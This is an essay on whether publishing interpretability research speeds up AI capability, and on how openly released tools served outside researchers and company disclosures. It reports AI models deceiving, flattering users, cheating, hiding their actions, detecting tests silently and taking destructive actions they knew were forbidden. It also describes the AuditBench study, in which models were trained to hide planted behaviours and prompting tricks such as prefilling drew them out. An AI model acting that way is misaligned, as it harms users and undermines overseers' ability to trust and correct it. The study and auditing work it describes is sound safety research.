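| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
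| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In the blog post *H3*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) describe a harder version of associative recall with 40 symbols. H3 scored 99.1% on it, compared with 27.1% for Gated State Spaces and 20.1% for S4D.

From the failures of the older designs, the team inferred that they lacked two abilities. They couldn't reliably remember the token that came after a particular event, and they couldn't compare tokens at different places in the text. H3 adds both. It makes three versions of the input, called Q, K and V as in attention, and combines them as

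Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V ),

where ⊙ means multiplying matching numbers together and each SSM is a small state space model. Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3" and later another "a". SSM_shift delays its input by one step, so when the layer reaches "3" it still has the preceding "a" available. The inner multiplication lets "3" through because the token before it was "a". SSM_diag then holds "3" in its summary for the rest of the text. When the second "a" arrives, the outer multiplication releases the stored "3" as the answer.

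Fu and colleagues wrote in the blog post that they had designed H3 explicitly to solve associative recall, so its near-perfect scores on the toy tasks show only that the design worked as intended. The real test was ordinary text, where they measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Among models with about 125 million parameters and the same training on a collection of web pages, S4D scored 24.9, Gated State Spaces 24.0, H3 21.0 and a transformer 20.6, so H3 had closed most of the gap with the transformer. When the team put two ordinary attention layers back into H3, the mixed model scored 19.6, one point better than the transformer.

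They then trained mixed models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest scored 5.4 on the Pile, a large public text collection, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, another group's transformer of the same size. A mixed model with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. The team released the code and the models.

### How much of H3 came from interpretability

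Fu and colleagues named the interpretability work as a source, and H3's design came from the tests that work inspired. H3 is therefore a case of the second route Hobbhahn and Chan described, in which a finding about existing models motivates a new model. But Anthropic contributed little to several parts of H3's development.

The H3 researchers credited associative recall to a 2016 paper by Ba, Hinton and colleagues, published long before anyone described induction heads. They called H3 "loosely inspired by linear attention", an earlier attempt to reduce attention's computation, and took the multiplications from there. H3's speed came partly from state space models and partly from FlashConv, a separate algorithm in the same paper that uses the hardware more efficiently. A group could have built FlashConv without reading Olsson and colleagues.

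On its own, H3 beat the older Gated State Spaces design by 3.0 points of perplexity. But when the team put two attention layers into Gated State Spaces, the mixed model scored 19.8, only 0.2 points behind the H3 mixture and also ahead of the transformer. So once two attention layers were present, the part of H3 that drew on interpretability made very little difference. The paper makes this comparison only at one small size, and the gap might have been wider in larger models. Still, it seems that the result people noticed, a model with hardly any attention beating a transformer, could mostly have been achieved without the research on induction heads.

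Solving the toy tasks also didn't guarantee good results on real ones. A pure H3 model with 125 million parameters averaged 40.4% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while GPT-Neo at the same size averaged 50.8%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the kind of in-context learning the toy tasks were meant to represent, H3 got 43.9% and GPT-Neo 47.2%. The mixed H3 model did better than both.

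Olsson and colleagues seem to have given the H3 team a good reason to choose these tasks over others, and a small experiment to run. Training a two-layer model on 5,000 short examples takes very little compute compared with training a full language model, and it showed directly what was missing. That could have saved the team some months. It probably brought dangerous capability forward by much less, because many other groups were working on more efficient alternatives to attention by other means.

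### Hyena, Mamba and the models that followed

Hazy Research later generalised H3 in its work on Hyena, which the reader in the 2023 discussion with Olah had worried about. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) showed that H3 corresponds to Hyena with two steps of filtering and multiplication, and that Hyena allows any number. They described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder, for instance by using more symbols. Hyena used no attention layers. At 335 million parameters it matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile with 20% less computation, and at a length of 64,000 tokens the Hyena operation ran 100 times as fast as FlashAttention, a highly optimised version of attention. All the language results were for models with under a billion parameters.

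Induction heads had become a standard test for new model designs by the end of 2023. *Mamba* (2023), which Tri Dao of the H3 team co-wrote, introduced a state space design and trained small models on induction sequences 256 tokens long, then tested them on sequences of up to 1,048,576. The paper reports that Mamba could solve the task perfectly because it could remember the relevant token and ignore everything in between. The interpretability finding provided a way to test Mamba, but the design's central idea, letting the model choose what to remember, doesn't depend on that finding.

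Developers have since built Mamba layers into large language models, usually alongside attention, as AI21 Labs did with Jamba in 2024. The line of design that ran through H3 therefore proved useful, and the case still counts even though attention remains in general use. But several steps separate Jamba from the induction-heads paper, and other ideas mattered more at those steps. In the terms of the model, the paper's contribution to *b* looks greater than zero but small, and nobody can say how small.

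*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the contribution more weight. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, wrote in it that the discovery of induction heads "led to better state space models", and he named H3 and BASED as examples. He was defending interpretability against colleagues who called it useless, so he had reason to present the connection as strong. People who want to publish interpretability research have reason to present the same connection as weak when the subject is risk.

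### "One tech tree"

Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher who replied to Hobbhahn and Chan, raised an objection that small effects like H3's don't answer. He agreed that interpretability had hardly helped capability so far, but attributed this to how poor it still was. He thought it would be useful for safety only if researchers understood language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand in ordinary code. Anyone who understood models that well would probably also see how to build much better ones, since people had found the existing designs largely by guesswork.

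In the discussion below the post, he described AI research as "one tech tree", a term from strategy games, where a player has to discover one technology before unlocking the next. He argued that quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. Likewise, how well you understand a network determines both how well you can align it and how much you can improve it. Some insights may help one of these goals a little more than the other, but he doubted that anyone could tell which ones in advance, and expected people to find out only years after publication.

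Hobbhahn and Chan agreed with much of this. They thought an interpretability tool's usefulness for capability was probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, and warned that the lack of spillover so far might mean only that interpretability was too far behind the best models to matter.

But if the two are proportional, the relative-progress argument still holds. The relationship is then b = k·a, where *k* is the months of capability progress that come with each month of safety progress. If *k* is a half, every result that brings safety forward by two months brings dangerous capability forward by one, so the shortfall still shrinks. Closing the hypothetical eight-month gap would take *a* = 16 and *b* = 8, so that both dates fall at month 32. Dangerous capability would then arrive eight months sooner, which would be hard on everyone preparing in other ways. Publishing fails to narrow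 the gap only if *k* is 1 or more, and proportionality alone doesn't show that it is.

Bushnaq also expected that directing a powerful system at a chosen goal would be harder than creating one, so anyone who solved alignment would have worked out most of how to build such a system along the way. If he is right, the knowledge needed for adequate interpretability includes most of the knowledge needed for dangerous capability. Safety research could then narrow the gap between S and C, but publishing could never bring S safely ahead of C, because the research that reached S would have reached C too. This claim weakens the argument for publishing much more than the image of the tree does, but it is harder to support because it is a guess about how difficult two unsolved problems are.

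Other researchers gave several replies of varying quality. Nanda also expected the two kinds of benefit to go together, but still judged interpretability much better on balance than ordinary capability work. Nanda's disagreement with Bushnaq is mostly about *k*.

One commenter argued that *k* should be low because so many skilled people are already trying to improve neural networks' performance that work with other aims will rarely find something they have missed. The same is true of proving theorems about neural networks, which few people consider dangerous. Safety researchers have far fewer methods to choose from, so a new one helps them more. H3 fits this argument fairly well, since the older design with two attention layers did almost as well without any help from induction heads. Another commenter replied that the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't working on weapons either.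 That is a fair warning about rare, large discoveries, which the crowding argument doesn't really address.

The kind of capability the research produces also matters. Hobbhahn and Chan imagined a breakthrough in understanding superposition that made transformers cheaper to run and easier to interpret. A world of such models might be safer than one that reached the same capability through more computing power and trial and error. But they doubted this would last, because developers would quickly tinker with the new models until they were opaque again. A commenter added that a powerful AI built from well-understood parts could still be hard to understand.

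Bushnaq's doubt that anyone can sort results in advance is the part of his view that bears most directly on the companies. Anthropic's infohazard review and Nanda's question about direct help to capability researchers both depend on people being able to do this. The induction-heads paper is some evidence for each side. A reviewer in 2022 might well have foreseen that an account of what attention is for would interest people designing alternatives to it. But the reviewer could not have known that the benefit would shrink to 0.2 points of perplexity in the mixed models, or that a year later researchers would be using an induction task to help judge new designs.

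### Cases from 2025 and 2026

If Bushnaq is right, spillover should grow as interpretability improves. The field has improved since 2023, so recent cases should show more spillover than H3 did.

The clearest new example in training again involves induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (January 2026) traced the heads to the training data that most influenced their formation. Much of that data was highly repetitive, mainly from LaTeX, a typesetting system, and XML, a format for structured data. The heads developed steadily during training, and the influential examples mostly affected how fast they did so. The researchers then used language models to extract the patterns in those examples and to write code that generated new text with the same patterns. Training on this artificial text made induction heads form sooner in models of several sizes, even though the researchers had used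 their smallest model to work out what to generate. In-context learning improved along with the heads.

This is closer to a direct insight than H3 was, because the researchers looked inside a model, found the training data that had produced a useful mechanism, and trained on more of it. But the likely saving is small. Induction heads in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied were in place by about 5 billion tokens, and Fu and colleagues trained their models on the Pile for 400 billion, so the ability appears after roughly 1% of a run of that length. The method would matter more if it worked for abilities that appear late in training and take a lot of compute to learn. It could also help safety researchers find out which training data produces deception.

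Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an example of the third route, tools that speed up experiments. They helped Anthropic trace the language fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to the training data, though Anthropic did not say how much time they saved.

Potts gave a broader list in August 2025. Besides H3, it included the discovery of register tokens, extra blank inputs that improved image models, and long study of how attention behaves, which he said had led to many basic improvements. He counted informal analysis of attention as interpretability, including the work that produced better ways of telling a transformer where each word is in a text, which helped models handle very long inputs. By that definition, the spillover into capability is large. But most of it comes from people who were already trying to improve models, and a safety team that kept its papers private would not have slowed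 them down much.

These cases show modest spillover, with no sign yet of the sharp growth that Bushnaq's view implies. But they come from published work, and if Anthropic or Google DeepMind had used interpretability to make training much cheaper, its own publication rules would probably have kept the result private. The published record therefore likely understates how useful interpretability is to the companies themselves, though a gain that stays inside a company is not a spillover from publishing.

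The evidence for *a*, the months that publishing saves on the way to adequate interpretability, is no better. In the same 2025 essay, Potts wrote that he still had no success story for interpretability and safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its standing instructions, and as far as the public knows nobody found a circuit responsible. Anthropic's 2026 investigation of the cheating by Claude Mythos Preview is a better example than any he had. But Anthropic used its own technique on its own model, so it would have benefited whether or not it published anything. The months in *a* have to come from readers outside the company who do safety work they couldn't otherwise have done.

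## Does open release bring in outside researchers who make a difference?

Supporters of open release expect it to bring in many outside researchers who make a difference. They think interpretability is too large a problem for one company, that outsiders can study much of it cheaply, and that interpretability tools improve when more people use them.

### The case for many hands

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. He said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but thought that immensely capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted far more people working on interpretability. He thought academics and independent researchers were well suited to it because much of it is basic science that doesn't need huge amounts of computing. He particularly invited neuroscientists,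 since recording activity is much easier in an artificial network than in a brain.

He also tried to provoke Anthropic's competitors, writing that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in business and that any competitor who disliked this should spend more on interpretability too. That aim fits awkwardly with his appeal to the whole scientific community, because a company that wants a unique advantage from a tool has a reason to keep the best version for itself.

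The argument that tools improve through use comes from LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* complained that people undervalue publication because they expect "a single clean insight" to solve interpretability. The commenter quoted another user, 1a3orn, who thought the field was partly about building tools. Cars, guns and PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, all got good through thousands of small changes.

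If one insight would solve the problem, a small trusted group could find it and keep it secret with little loss. But if the solution is a software package that everyone installs, secrecy shuts out the people who would report bugs and write missing parts. 1a3orn expected open tools to speed up capabilities too, and would have accepted getting those capabilities six months sooner if it meant people routinely looked inside their models.

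Hobbhahn and Chan thought most of the direct safety benefit of a project comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. James Payor, who commented on their article, preferred invitation-only workshops. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne replied, in effect, that academics will publish something anyway, so it is better to recruit them into interpretability, even if they drift towards the parts that also help capability. Even *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, which argues for eventually doing the work in private, acknowledges that closing the field would hinder its growth.

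### What the companies released, and for which models

These are the main releases of tools from 2023 to mid-2026:

| Release | What outsiders received | Models covered | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, neuron explanations (2023) | Code, and GPT-4's description of every neuron | GPT-2 XL | To help others find better ways of explaining neurons |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 features (2024) | Code and trained sparse autoencoders | GPT-2 Small | To make autoencoders easier to train at scale |
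| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope (2024) | Trained sparse autoencoders | Gemma 2 | To help researchers understand how the models work inside |
| Anthropic, circuit tracing (May 2025) | Code and a web interface | Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b | To make it easier for the wider community to study language models |
| OpenAI, sparse models (2025) | A small model with most of its connections set to zero | CircuitGPT-Python | To get circuits simple enough for people to read |
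| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer | Gemma 3, base and chat versions | To speed up defences against jailbreaks, false answers and flattery |
| Anthropic, natural language autoencoders (May 2026) | Training code and trained autoencoders | Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, among others | To let others try the method and develop it |
| Anthropic, Jacobian lens (July 2026) | Code and an online demonstration | Several open-weight models | To share the core methods |

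Several of these releases came from research on much larger models. OpenAI's 2024 study found features in GPT-4, but the autoencoders that outsiders could download worked only on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders on Claude. In this method, one copy of the model learns to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and another learns to rebuild the activity from the description. Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had deliberately given a hidden motive. An auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method and in fewer than 3% without it. Anthropic released the method with trained versions for open models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so outsiders could try it but not repeat that test on Claude.

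The same is true of the circuit-tracing tools and the Jacobian lens. In October 2026, people could not explore any version of Claude or Gemini on Neuronpedia, an open-source website that hosts interpretability tools from many groups. The OpenAI models available there were GPT-2 Small, the small sparse model and GPT-OSS-20B, and OpenAI had published the weights of all three.

Keeping a model's weights private limits what outsiders can find out about it. Google DeepMind built interpretability tools for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, partly because some behaviours appear only in larger models. By that reasoning, the behaviours that worry people most may be missing from a 27-billion-parameter model.

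### Who used the tools

Outside contributions are a better sign of use than download counts, which would mix finished projects with people who opened a demonstration once. In October 2026 Neuronpedia listed 35 releases. About ten came from the three companies and people on Anthropic's research fellowship. The others came from Stanford, EleutherAI, Apollo Research, Alibaba, Fudan University and several individuals, including David Chanin, who contributed five. That is a lot of activity for a small field, although many of the entries are autoencoders for another open model and don't report a finding about safety.

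Circuit tracing is the best-documented case of an open release bringing in outside researchers. Anthropic's own first graphs for Gemma used transcoders from a competitor's release, Google's Gemma Scope. In August 2025, about ten weeks after Anthropic released its code, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions of the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that four teams divided up the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder, and that one team would have been slower. Lin was not a neutral observer, because he works with Anthropic and created Neuronpedia, which Anthropic helps to fund.

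Lin also repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. When he suppressed the "Texas" step, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. When he suppressed the "capital" step, it answered "Texas", and when he added a California feature, it answered "Sacramento". Anthropic had reported much the same behaviour in Claude, so his test is some evidence that the method finds mechanisms common to different companies' models. The test was small and used an example that Anthropic had chosen for its clarity.

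Since then, outsiders have filled at least one gap that Anthropic had acknowledged. Its original method didn't explain the attention layers, and a team at Fudan University in Shanghai has published a version that does. Neuronpedia reports that the library now also accepts a kind of transcoder trained by researchers at Meta, and credits Michael Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Chanin with the update that let users trace circuits in Gemma 3. This is the sort of gradual improvement that 1a3orn had in mind, though Hanna wrote the original library as an Anthropic fellow, so it is hard to separate insiders from outsiders. Nanda likewise supervises fellows at MATS, a training programme that often takes people with no research experience.

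Lin also wrote that Anthropic's staff had spent significant time helping other organisations understand and implement the method, so the code alone might have achieved much less.

Amodei was right that people can start cheaply. The documentation for Anthropic's library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, includes a tutorial that reproduces some of the original findings using Google's free online computing. But being able to start doesn't mean they can do useful safety work. In August 2025 Neuronpedia limited graphs of one newly added model to 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, while a model that deceives its users might do so over a conversation hundreds of times longer.

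How much outsiders can improve a tool also depends on whether its makers accept their changes. Anthropic accepts outside changes to its natural language autoencoders. Within ten days of the launch, Lin and Chanin were asking volunteers for tests of whether the descriptions are reliable, because the method sometimes invents things. They had also found that it could describe some sparse autoencoder features, which it wasn't designed to do, and they said they had no idea why it worked. The notes for the Jacobian lens code, *jacobian-lens*, describe it as unmaintained and closed to contributions, at least in the copy on a third-party site. People can still copy and modify the code, but their changes won't be merged into a shared version.

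### Faults that outsiders found

Perhaps the clearest benefit of Gemma Scope was that outside researchers could find its flaws. In 2024 Chanin and several colleagues found a fault in many sparse autoencoders that they called feature absorption. A feature that seems to stand for "words beginning with S" might fail to activate on "snake" because a more specific snake feature activates instead. Training rewards this because the autoencoder uses one fewer feature. Anyone who relied on the general feature to detect something would miss cases without knowing it.

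In 2025 Nanda and three researchers from outside Google published a partial fix, named after Matryoshka dolls. During training, the autoencoder has to rebuild the model's activity several times, first from a small group of its features and then from larger groups that contain the smaller one. Because the smallest group has to work reasonably well alone, its features must cover special cases that later features might otherwise handle. Google DeepMind used a version of the technique in Gemma Scope 2 and wrote that it fixed certain flaws discovered in the first release.

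In this case, outside researchers found a problem in the kind of tool a company had released and helped to fix it, and the company adopted the fix within about eighteen months of releasing Gemma Scope. But better sparse autoencoders help with safety only if sparse autoencoders are useful, and in 2025 their usefulness came into doubt.

In January 2025, researchers in Stanford's natural language processing group published a set of tests called AxBench, subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". They compared ways of steering a model towards a concept, such as making it write about the Golden Gate Bridge, and ways of detecting a concept in its internal activity. Prompting the model steered it better than changing its features did. They ran the tests on Gemma 2 with the Gemma Scope autoencoders, so they used tools Google had released to show those tools' weaknesses.

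Google DeepMind's own team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It had tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that works directly on the model's raw activity, did better. The team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the wider move away from complete reverse-engineering that Nanda also described in his talk.

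Later that month the team released Gemma Scope 2 anyway. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions the change of priorities and says the team hopes the tools will still be useful to the community. That is reasonable, since other researchers may find uses that the team missed. The release was also large, with autoencoders for three places in every layer of ten models. But a company gives up little when it publishes tools it no longer regards as central, so Gemma Scope 2 is weak evidence about whether Google DeepMind would share a method it was relying on. Outsiders may also have gained less than the size of the release suggests, because by the time they received the best autoencoders available, two serious tests had suggested that simpler methods worked better for some practical purposes.

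In October 2026 an outsider challenged the reason for using sparse autoencoders. Researchers had turned to them because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that poor tools were largely to blame. One well-known puzzle was a neuron in an image model that responded both to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata decided that it detects pointy things. Consistent with this, it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann or a snail's shell. He had worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations in 2023, when the researchers could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

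OpenAI staff were excited about the work, and one of them thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thought it was good but oversold. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the units he audited in Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, have one main function. The 2023 figure was 1.7%, but it came from a different procedure, so the two are not directly comparable. Nanda doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since it might contribute to something dangerous only in combination with another neuron.

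If even half of Cammarata's claims are right, he has contributed more to the field than most of the releases in the table, and all the models he studied had public weights. He learned part of the subject at OpenAI, so he is not a typical outsider, and he may soon be an insider again. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

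### What would have happened without the releases

Some outsiders can reproduce the research without the code. In 2026 one person rebuilt the Jacobian lens and its main experiments on an Apple laptop, using small models from Alibaba and Google, and published the result as *JLence*. The author worked from the description of the method, believing that Anthropic had released no code. Anthropic's announcement mentions a code repository, so the author either started before the repository appeared or missed it.

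Rebuilding it was feasible because the method is simple. For every word the model knows, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later on. Written as a calculation, it is

lens(h) = unembed(J·h),

where h is the activity at one layer and J is an average, over many texts, of how a small change in that activity carries through to the last layer. "Unembed" is the model's own step for turning its last layer into scores for words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through Claude's processing, and when the researchers swapped that pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. A competent programmer who has read this can rebuild the method in a few hundred lines, as Goodfire had earlier rebuilt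 circuit tracing from the paper. For a method like this, the paper matters far more than the code.

Joseph Bloom trained a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, and EleutherAI and the Fudan team trained theirs for Llama 3.1 8B, but few individuals or small organisations could have covered every layer of a whole family of models. Without Gemma Scope, AxBench would probably have tested a smaller set of autoencoders, and its criticism would have been easier to dismiss as applying only to poorly trained ones. Google DeepMind would still have run the tests that gave it negative results, because its team did that work internally, but it might not have published them.

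All of this outside work depended on models with public weights, which Google, Meta and Alibaba released mainly for other purposes. Without those models, outsiders would have had little to use Anthropic's papers and tools on. Some of the credit people give open interpretability research therefore belongs to open-weight models, which carry much larger risks.

Outsiders have sometimes helped more through private contact than by reading what a company had published. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic before the Jacobian lens paper came out. The two neuroscientists, who had helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper, were the kind of readers Amodei had asked for. They influenced the work by invitation, and Anthropic's report changed partly in response to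 their questions.

Companies have since moved towards problems that outsiders can't easily study. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from fully reverse-engineering models to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading its written reasoning catches less. The team also investigates real incidents to learn what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a computer system or tried to hide what it had done.

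Outsiders need access to the model itself to investigate those incidents, since studying Gemma isn't enough, and Anthropic has begun to grant this access to a few. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would get access to internal tools broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They may publish their assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Researchers without such access can still improve the Jacobian lens on an open model, but only Anthropic, or someone it lets in, can check whether the improvement works on Mythos.

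## Publication as proof to outsiders, and as company interest

Companies also publish interpretability research to convince people, for example, that a model is safe enough to release or too dangerous for anyone to release. A developer's word alone is weak evidence for either claim. If the developer explains its method and evidence, outsiders can check the claim, and competitors may feel they have to do the same.

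### Sounding the alarm

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic hoped that researchers who could reliably detect bad behaviour would find ways to train models without it. In the meantime, it wrote, they could warn others that the models were unsafe and should not be deployed. It hoped interpretability might eventually allow auditors to read through a model's algorithms, much as in a code review, and either find a fault or give a strong guarantee of safety. If alignment turned out to be nearly impossible, this kind of research would have to supply "a very strong case for halting" the development of advanced AI.

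A warning of that kind would matter most when nothing looked wrong. Anthropic pointed out that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. Amodei compared asking a model about its intentions to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, where the answer can tell you something but you can't rely on it. In April 2025 he wrote that researchers had made models deceive in somewhat artificial experiments, but nobody had caught one thinking deceitful, power-hungry thoughts in the real world. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence.

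Because AI is worth so much money, he doubted that even companies within democratic countries would slow down to address a risk. He thought such evidence, if truly compelling, would make a slowdown "just barely possible".

Real attacks and cover-ups by AI models have since provided some alarming evidence, though they don't prove a general drive for power. Anthropic's interpretability team now investigates these incidents, largely after the fact, and in December 2026 Lindsey listed "legible public communication" about their causes among the needs his team serves. Anthropic has published posts on several of the incidents. A regulator would want to know whether a model broke into a computer by mistake or while representing the act as forbidden, and a log of its actions may not show which.

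Amodei's argument about pressure on competitors concerns a narrower kind of disclosure. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and everyone could see which companies behaved more responsibly. He thought this would encourage a "race to the top". He didn't want governments to mandate the tests yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

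This argument for publishing research is weaker than it appears, because a company could obey such a rule by listing its tests and results without giving enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Customers could still compare companies, and competitors would learn much less.

### Searching for a planted fault

A method for finding faults in models is hard to trust if it has never had to find one, so researchers plant faults to test it. Amodei described an experiment in which one team gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. He didn't say whether they would have succeeded without the tools.

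*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of exercise into a test that anyone with enough computing power can repeat. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. For each behaviour, some versions learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the fictitious model had shown it.

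The models then often admitted the behaviour when asked, which a model competently hiding something would not do. The team therefore trained them not to confess, using two methods, and the one that explicitly penalised confessions worked better. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 did the searching. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the search 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

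The most successful tools changed how the agent prompted the target. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling makes it begin its answer with words the agent chose. All three can get past training that taught the model to withhold information in its usual role. They helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them.

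| Tool added to ordinary chat | Searches that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

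Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these five tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty made the agent considerably worse.

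Some of this may be due to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good clues in separate tests and still not help, because the agent used it too little, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from them. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so a stronger agent might get more out of the same tools.

The team released the models, the training data, the agent and the evaluation code, so an outsider can rerun the whole contest, add a new tool, and check the claim that interpretability did worse than clever prompting. But an outsider can't check whether the same ranking would hold for Claude, because that would require access to Claude's internal activity.

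Success with planted faults is also an uncertain guide to success with natural ones, because results can depend heavily on how researchers plant the fault. *AuditBench* found that the best prompting tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of document-trained models, but its advantage mostly disappeared on conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses similar contests, also calls it unclear whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

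Anthropic has also looked for natural faults in a commercial model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes using the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The audit found cases where Claude's internal activity indicated that it had detected a test, although it had not written so. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than with customers.

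The team had to back up these cases with other methods because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. Outsiders can test how accurate such descriptions are only on open models, and they can't find out which cases from Claude the team looked at and left out.

### What companies disclose about their flagship models

AI companies usually release a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. These reports contain much of what the public knows about how the companies use interpretability on their best models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour, including sparse autoencoder features and the graphs it had used for the Dallas example.

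By June, Anthropic was reporting findings from such work. It disclosed in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Just before this admission, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 behaved in a more aligned way than other developers' models. Outside readers had to take the company's word for both claims, but they had more reason to believe the admission. A company gains little by inventing evidence that its product knowingly breaks the rules, but it would want to call its product the safest on the market even if it weren't.

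Even an admission can be good for business, though, because it can earn the company a reputation for honesty. Customers who read a warning that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable.

So far the race to the top has been only partial. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi compared Anthropic's card for that model with Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, released at about the same time in late 2025. Google's report was a brief overview that often described a test without giving the result. Anthropic's card ran to 150 pages, although Zvi complained that Anthropic also withheld several test results. Google was apparently under little pressure at that point to match Anthropic.

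OpenAI is a better example. Lindsey cites its report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is unflattering, much like the one Anthropic published about Mythos 5.2, although it concerns what a model writes and not its internal activity. The companies have also begun to give outside evaluators inside access, which lets them check claims about a flagship model that readers of a paper can't. Anthropic's arrangement with METR became public in October 2026, and in November Zvi mentioned OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded" evaluators in *AI #195*. This is the sort of imitation Amodei hoped for, but it's hard to say how much published research contributed to it.

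### What the company gains

Amodei's April 2025 essay also served Anthropic's interests. Besides warning about opaque models, he told readers that Anthropic was hiring for its interpretability team and investing in interpretability startups. He wanted the research to give Anthropic a commercial advantage, mainly in industries that place a high value on explanations for decisions. His example was mortgage assessments, where opaque models are unusable because the law requires explainable decisions. A company that wants to sell to lenders gains if published research persuades regulators that its explanations are real. Competitors see commercial value in the field too. The Information reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire.

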